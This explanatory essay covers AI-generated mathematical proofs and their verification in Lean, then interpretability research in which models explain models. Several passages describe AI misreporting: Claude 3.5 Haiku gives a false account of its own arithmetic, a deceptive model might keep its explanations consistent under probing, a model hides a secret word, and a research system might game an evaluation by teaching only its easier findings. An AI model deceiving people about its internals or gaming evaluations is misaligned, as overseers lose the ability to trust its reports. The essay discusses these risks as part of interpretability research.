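
On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, for about 42% of the main results.

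OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Others were hard to read. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

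In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, with Claude's help, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Techno-Science's *After Claude’s breakthrough, will mathematicians change careers?* (2026) says that definitive acceptance will take longer.

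One person reading a line every 30 seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 48 years to read those 17 million lines. A team of 500 could do it in about five weeks. Each member would then know that about 34,000 lines contained no mistake, which the checker had already established, but the team might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

Even after a checker approves a proof, people who only want to know that the result holds also have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone defined "map" to cover only maps with up to ten countries, Lean would accept a correct proof that four colours are enough for all of them, but that wouldn't be the four-colour theorem. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on Peter Woit's physics blog, makes a similar complaint about another OpenAI manuscript. The company described one result as a completion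 of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles, but the post objects that the construction has no Higgs field.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluids, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper to understand why the result holds may therefore be learning an argument that no computer has checked. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction applies here too, because the paper and the code reach the same conclusion by different steps.

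Until recently, specialists spent months or years translating an advanced proof into a language like Lean, and they had to understand every step. If a model writes the code, nobody has to understand the steps. In a lecture at Caltech three days after OpenAI's release, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that optimising for it alone now harms mathematics.

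### A model as a teacher

Perhaps a model could teach people what it knows as well as give them answers. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should help people understand it through conversation. The model would track what the person knows and where they are confused, and offer explanations they hadn't asked for. In the process, the person would build a better picture of the model.

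To measure success, researchers would test the person on new cases. Suppose that $f(x,y)$ says whether the model would rate $y$ as a good reply to the prompt $x$, and that $\hat{c}$ is the person's guess. The score is how often

$$\hat{c} = f(x,y)$$

for examples that didn't come up in the conversation. The model might explain that it likes flowery language, for instance, and the person would then try to predict its ratings of other replies. This is a form of simulatability, except that the person learns by asking questions instead of by studying a fixed explanation. Kim and colleagues also imagine a chess model that finds out which positions a player struggles with and designs puzzles to match. The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero had only examples to go on.

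These examples are all hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no trial. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary teaching. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard (2025) found that physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in an interactive class. But the researchers had given the tutor correct solutions to work from, and nobody has a similar set of correct answers about how a large language model works.

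Trials would also be hard to run because a learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two people get the same one. Kim and colleagues suggest that other language models could take the learner's place in early tests, though a method that teaches a language model well may not teach people.

Models have little insight into why they behave as they do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, it gave a false account of its own steps. A student who believed that account would still get a perfect score on a test of predicting the model's answers to such sums. To catch the mistake, the test would have to include questions about what happens when researchers change something inside the model.

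A similar measure could apply to machines that do research. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their beliefs, and expects that they could investigate things too complicated for unaided human science. Such a system could do all this without improving human understanding, so evaluators could judge it partly by how much its teaching improves human performance. For example, one group of chemists would get only the system's results, while another would also get lessons from it. Both groups would then work on new problems without the system, and the difference in their performance would measure how well it teaches.

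Unreadable manuscripts would fail this test, but a system might do well by teaching only the easier half of what it had found. The chemists would also have learned about chemistry through the network, and they might understand the network itself no better than before.

### Who explains the explainer?

Researchers already use models to explain models. A language model wrote the programs that imitate attention heads, and activation oracles answer questions about other models' activations. If people rely on model B's account of model A, they need a reason to trust B. If that reason is model C's account of B, they need a reason to trust C too, so at some point they need a reason for trust that doesn't come from another model's explanation.

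In mathematics, it doesn't matter how opaque Claude is, because its proof has to pass a check by Lean's kernel, a small piece of code. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and according to Hindustan Times, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small program that people can read is enough to do it. There is no such program for checking a claim about a neural network like "this feature stands for Texas".

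Researchers can test the claim by experiment, though, as those at Anthropic did when they swapped in the features for California. Kim and colleagues suggest running such experiments while talking with the model, as surgeons do with patients during awake brain surgery. Researchers would alter connections or activations while the model explained what was happening, and a deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with what they could see.

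Researchers don't have to trust the explainer for such a test to work. If each of its predictions had an even chance of coming true by luck, the chance of twenty correct predictions in a row would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx \text{one in a million.}$$

However, a good test record doesn't rule out rare failures. An explainer that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. The tests are also weak evidence about situations unlike the ones researchers tried, and if another model chooses what to try, people need a reason to trust its choices. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and think methods that examine the internals directly may suit high-stakes uses better. Even when an explainer passes every test, people may not know why it is right.

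### Trusting a good record

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation they can't follow, as long as the simulation is reliable. They adapt reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how eyes work.

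Durán and Formanek list four ways the makers of a simulation can gather evidence that it is reliable: testing the code and comparing its results with measurements, checking whether different models agree, looking at the simulation's history of successes and failures, and asking experts. In a later version, which Oh summarises, Durán also considers how scientific communities come to accept a method. The theory stops the regress when applied to machine explainers, because an explainer needs a good record rather than an explainer of its own.

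Such a record is hard to build for explanations of networks. A forecaster can check a prediction of rain against the weather, but interpretability researchers rarely have a true explanation to compare with the one they are testing, as Oh points out. Goel and colleagues addressed this by planting known changes in their models. However, their topic adapter failed on headlines, so a good record on one kind of question may be little evidence of reliability on another.

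People also need to see where AI systems fail. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks OpenAI should publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Knowing how often the model offered a wrong proof would be even more useful for judging its reliability.

Even a tool that had always been right would give people reason to believe its answers without showing them how the model works. Someone who filters an activation oracle's answers as Bauer and colleagues did has good reason to believe the oracle has correctly named a model's secret word, but still can't say how the model stores the word or keeps from revealing it. Knowing the word is enough for some purposes. But to judge whether the model would also hide something more dangerous, they need to know how the hiding works, because the oracle's record doesn't cover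 that case.
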